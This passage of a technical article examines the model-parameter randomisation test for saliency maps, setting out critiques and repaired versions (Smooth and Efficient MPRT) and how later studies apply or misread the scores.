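Other similarity measures have the same weakness. Rank correlation is also close to zero for unrelated maps. If both maps are scaled so that their average squared value is 1, the average squared difference between two unrelated maps with mean zero is 1 + 1 = 2. The gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2 in the experiments, which the researchers take as a sign of noise from shattered gradients. But a noise-free method would also score 2 if the trained and random networks relied on unrelated pixels, so the score can't distinguish a noisy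 method from one that responds fully to the weights.

Computing each map twice on the unchanged network would detect a program that outputs random numbers, because its two maps would differ. It wouldn't show how much of a gradient map is noise, because the gradient of a given network at a given image is always the same.

The result also depends on how the maps are scaled. The 2018 tests divided each map by its largest value, which a single extreme pixel can determine. If that pixel rises from 1 to 10 after randomisation and the others stay the same, their scaled values fall to a tenth of what they were. Binder and colleagues instead divided by the square root of the average squared value, which depends on all the pixels.

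Independent noise lowers the similarity between maps made before and after randomisation, so low similarity is weak evidence in favour of a method. High similarity is harder to dismiss for the same reason, so Binder and colleagues needed a second argument to defend methods whose maps hardly change.

### What survives when the upper layers are random

A partly randomised network computes g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and g is the random layers above them. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output respond to it. A faithful heatmap should give that pixel zero both before and after randomisation, so the two maps should share some blank areas.

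Binder and colleagues kept the first part of a trained VGG-16, up to layer 12, and randomised everything above it five times. In the LRP maps, facial features, the outline of a fish, a flagstick and a ball stayed prominent, while a lake, skin and grass stayed unimportant. They also applied LRP to the sum of the activations at layer 12, which doesn't involve the upper layers. Uniform surfaces such as the lake already received little relevance in this case.

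The experiment is somewhat circular because it used LRP to identify the unimportant areas. The logical argument also applies to only some of the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient is zero wherever small changes to the input don't affect φ, whatever the weights above. Yet gradient maps changed a great deal, so pixels that have no effect on φ are unlikely to explain most of the similarity between LRP maps.

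A second theorem covers pixels that have some effect. It compares a group of large activations with a group of small ones that feed the same unit through weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The small group has at most a 3% chance of matching the large group's total contribution when that total is positive, the groups are equal in size, and every large activation is at least ten times every small one. If there are nine times as many small activations as large ones, the chance is at most 9%. Probabilities estimated from the three networks' activations were also low. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers therefore tend to dominate the output even when the layers above are random.

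This theorem applies to a single unit, and the evidence that the effect persists through many random layers comes from example heatmaps. The theorem also covers only the size of a contribution, not its sign. Random weights can turn evidence for a class into evidence against it, so the maps from before and after randomisation look most alike when the comparison ignores signs.

Skip connections preserve part of the calculation more directly. Suppose a score of 8 consists of 6 from a skip connection and 2 from the block it bypasses. If randomising the block changes its contribution to −1, the score falls to 5, but the skip connection still supplies 6. Binder and colleagues randomised a convolution in the last group of layers of a ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 logits before and after were clearly correlated. LRP can separate the relevance passing through the skip connection from that passing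 through the block. The skip connection's relevance stayed almost the same, while the block's changed strongly but was too small to alter the whole map much.

If randomising a layer barely changes the network's output, for example because a skip connection bypasses that layer, a faithful map should also change little. But no skip connection bypasses the final layer, which computes the class scores, and VGG-16 has no skip connections at all. This reasoning therefore doesn't justify a map that stays virtually identical after the final layer of VGG-16 is randomised.

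### Signs, tasks and random weights

Other objections concern how researchers run the test. *A Note about* (2018), by Sundararajan and Taly, responds to an early version of the test in the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). It shows that Integrated Gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. Sundararajan and Taly also printed the sum of the values under each heatmap of a digit. This sum approximates the difference between the logit for the digit and the logit for a black image. Rescaling the heatmap for display hides changes in the sum, even though they are real changes in the explanation.

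Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the similarity comes from multiplying by the input. They computed Integrated Gradients with and without the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) while randomising an Inception network. SSIM was almost half as high without the factor. The rank correlation was close to zero for both versions once the last layer was randomised, so the choice of similarity measure also mattered.

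The factor made little difference in BERT, where both versions changed completely after randomisation. Each token is a long vector, and summing its attributions lets positive and negative values cancel, which removes most of the structure from the input. The same method can therefore appear to fail on photographs and pass on text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues averaged their results over only ten examples of each, but the explanation follows from how the scores are summed.

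The method of randomising the weights also varies. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used Xavier initialisation, which scales the random weights to the number of connections in each layer. They suspected that the method affects how smooth the resulting network is, but tried only this one. Their infidelity measure, which records how badly a heatmap predicts changes in the output, fell from 2.8 to 0.06 after they randomised the last layer and exceeded 12 million two stages later. These swings probably reflect huge changes in the scale of the network's output as well as in the quality of the explanations.

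A guide for climate scientists, *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), adds noise to the trained weights instead of replacing them. If the noise is too weak to change the prediction, even a faithful heatmap may change little. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists a variant that leaves the weights unchanged and inserts a random activation vector at one layer. These procedures disturb the network to different degrees, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

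The task can make a sound method appear to fail. In MNIST, the digit is the only object in the image, so maps from a trained network and a random one may both reasonably highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images researchers use for the comparison. They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use only part of what a random network responds to.

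One task used MNIST digits with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added. One network learned to identify the added shape and another the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Another task used pairs of small photographs placed side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The classes were split into two groups, and a network trained to name only the photograph from the first group reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples shown, plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. For the paired photographs, the random network's maps highlighted both halves.

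Yona and Greenfeld conclude that both methods pass, and that the test may be too weak to show which is better. Their evidence is a few heatmaps judged by eye. But the digit network and the shape network produced different guided maps, which supports Zheng and colleagues' more modest claim that such maps show what information a particular network uses.

### Class-insensitivity without random weights

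None of this shows that guided backpropagation can explain why a network chose one class over another. Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, including their early layers, and always explained the predicted or correct class. They did not request a map for "banana" from the unchanged espresso network. If that map had highlighted the espresso in the same way, guided backpropagation would have passed their test even though its maps did not depend on the class being explained.

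The random-logit test that Sixt and colleagues used compares maps for two different outputs of the same trained network, so objections about random weights or unrealistic networks don't apply. Noise can't explain the result either, because noise makes maps less similar, and the failing methods' maps were almost identical.

Part of Binder and colleagues' second argument still applies. Pixels that the lower layers ignore are irrelevant to every class, so even faithful maps for two classes should share some blank areas. But the maps should differ in the areas the network uses, at least when one animal is evidence for the first class and another is evidence for the second. Maps this close to identical do not show that difference.

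The objections therefore weaken the case against LRP more than the case against guided backpropagation, because some LRP composites are more class-sensitive than z-plus. In the VGG-16 experiment, Binder and colleagues used a composite that applied the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the γ rule in the convolutions, with γ decreasing from 1 to 0.01 with depth. A z-plus map's failure in a randomisation test is weak evidence about such a composite, and z-plus can't be defended by citing the composite's good result in a removal test.

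Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so even a class-insensitive map can do well in a removal test by finding that object. This also makes the original disagreement less puzzling. Binder and colleagues didn't include an edge detector in their removal test. Including one would have shown how much of guided backpropagation's success depended on the network.

### Averaging out noise and measuring complexity

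Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. Weber and another member of the team, Lapuschkin, had also worked on the 2022 critique. The first repair, Smooth MPRT (MPRT stands for model parameter randomisation test), averages each heatmap over N slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing the two networks:

ρ((1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ, (1/N) Σᵢ êᵢ)

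Here eᵢ is the trained network's map for the i-th copy, êᵢ is the randomised network's map for the same copy, and ρ is a similarity measure such as SSIM. This applies SmoothGrad's averaging to every method. Using more than 50 copies changed the results little.

Averaging made the gradient and SmoothGrad maps more similar after randomisation and hardly affected z-plus or guided backpropagation, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts. But averaging had little effect on the ranking. The largest difference in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on an 18-layer ResNet, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

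The second repair, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex the map becomes when all the weights are random:

(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

The complexity ξ is the entropy of a histogram of pixel values, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the fraction of pixels in the i-th bin. Suppose a trained network's map has six of its eight pixels in one bin and two in another, which gives an entropy of 0.56. If the random network's map has two pixels in each of four bins, its entropy is 1.39 and the score is about 1.5. A program that prints random numbers produces high-entropy maps for both networks, so it scores about 0. The test needs only two heatmaps per image, so it takes less computation than the original.

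But entropy doesn't depend on where the values are. If randomisation moved all the relevance from a dog on the left to the grass on the right, with the same distribution of values, the score would be 0 even though the explanation had changed completely. The test also assumes that an explanation of a random network should be more complex than one of a trained network, which isn't obvious when the trained network relies on scattered details.

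In tests of ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, no method was consistently best. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. Random maps generally ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, but LRP with the ε rule, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad sometimes ranked below them by small margins.

Hedström and colleagues then examined how reliable the tests are. A reliable test should give stable scores after a slight disturbance to the images or weights and different scores after a severe one. One of the repaired versions scored highest for reliability in all 16 comparisons, but the scores ranged only from about 0.52 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, and many differences were within the margin of error. Stability also doesn't establish that a test measures faithfulness.

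The researchers also report that every method's heatmaps changed to some degree, so all of them pass if the test only checks whether heatmaps depend on the weights. This doesn't contradict Sixt and colleagues, because Efficient MPRT randomises every layer, the main Smooth MPRT experiments worked from the first layer up, and guided backpropagation maps do change when the early layers change. These versions avoid the problem of lower-layer features surviving randomisation, but they no longer test the final layer separately, which is where guided backpropagation fails.

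### Rejecting a method or ranking several

Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's parameters should affect its explanations. They object to treating a larger change as a better result, and recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect. If one method's SSIM falls to 0.1 and another's to 0.4, both methods are sensitive to the weights. The difference between the two scores may come from noise, from features that survived in the lower layers or from the scaling of the maps.

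A failure can be a good reason to reject a method for a particular purpose. A map that stays the same when the final layer is randomised can't explain the choice of class, though it may still show what the convolutional layers respond to. Sarpong and Commey point out that passing the test is necessary for an explanation but doesn't make it informative.

SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, clearly failed the test in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026). The paper randomised the last three layers of VGG-16, which turn the convolutional features into class scores, and found a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the old and new maps. It cites the 2022 critique and treats the test as one diagnostic among several, but a correlation this high is a good reason not to use these maps to explain why the network chose a class.

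Researchers still use the scores to rank methods. The climate guide averages the rank correlation over all layers and treats a lower average as better, which rewards noise. *Playing the Network Backward* leaves out SSIM because of the 2022 critique but reports the rank correlation of absolute values. This measure discards the signs, and noise can also lower it.

The repaired tests are easy to misread as well. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) applied the original test and both repairs to Grad-CAM, using 90 versions of three convolutional networks saved at different stages of training. Nearly all the scores were zero or very small, and the researchers concluded that these tests don't suit Grad-CAM. But they describe a lower score as better on all three tests. In Efficient MPRT, a higher score is better, because it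 means that the map became more complex. A score near zero is therefore a poor result only in Efficient MPRT, since the other two tests measure similarity.

Some recent studies use the tests more cautiously. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, combines Efficient MPRT with the random-logit test to check whether maps depend on both the learned weights and the choice of class. In *qZACH-ViT*, some maps remained highly similar after randomisation, so the researchers treated the same methods' good results in tests that altered the input with caution. Binder and colleagues had instead used similar results to question the randomisation test.

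A pass-or-fail decision needs a threshold, and controls can supply one. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting models of the Earth system, randomises all the weights with five different seeds. It compares the trained model's heatmap with those of the random models, the random models' heatmaps with each other, and all of these heatmaps with the input. Suppose the trained and random maps have a correlation of 0.3. If two random models' maps also have a correlation of 0.3, the similarity probably comes from the input or the architecture, and the method has responded to the learned weights as much as could be expected. If the random models' maps have a correlation of only 0.05, some of the similarity between the trained and random maps is still unexplained.
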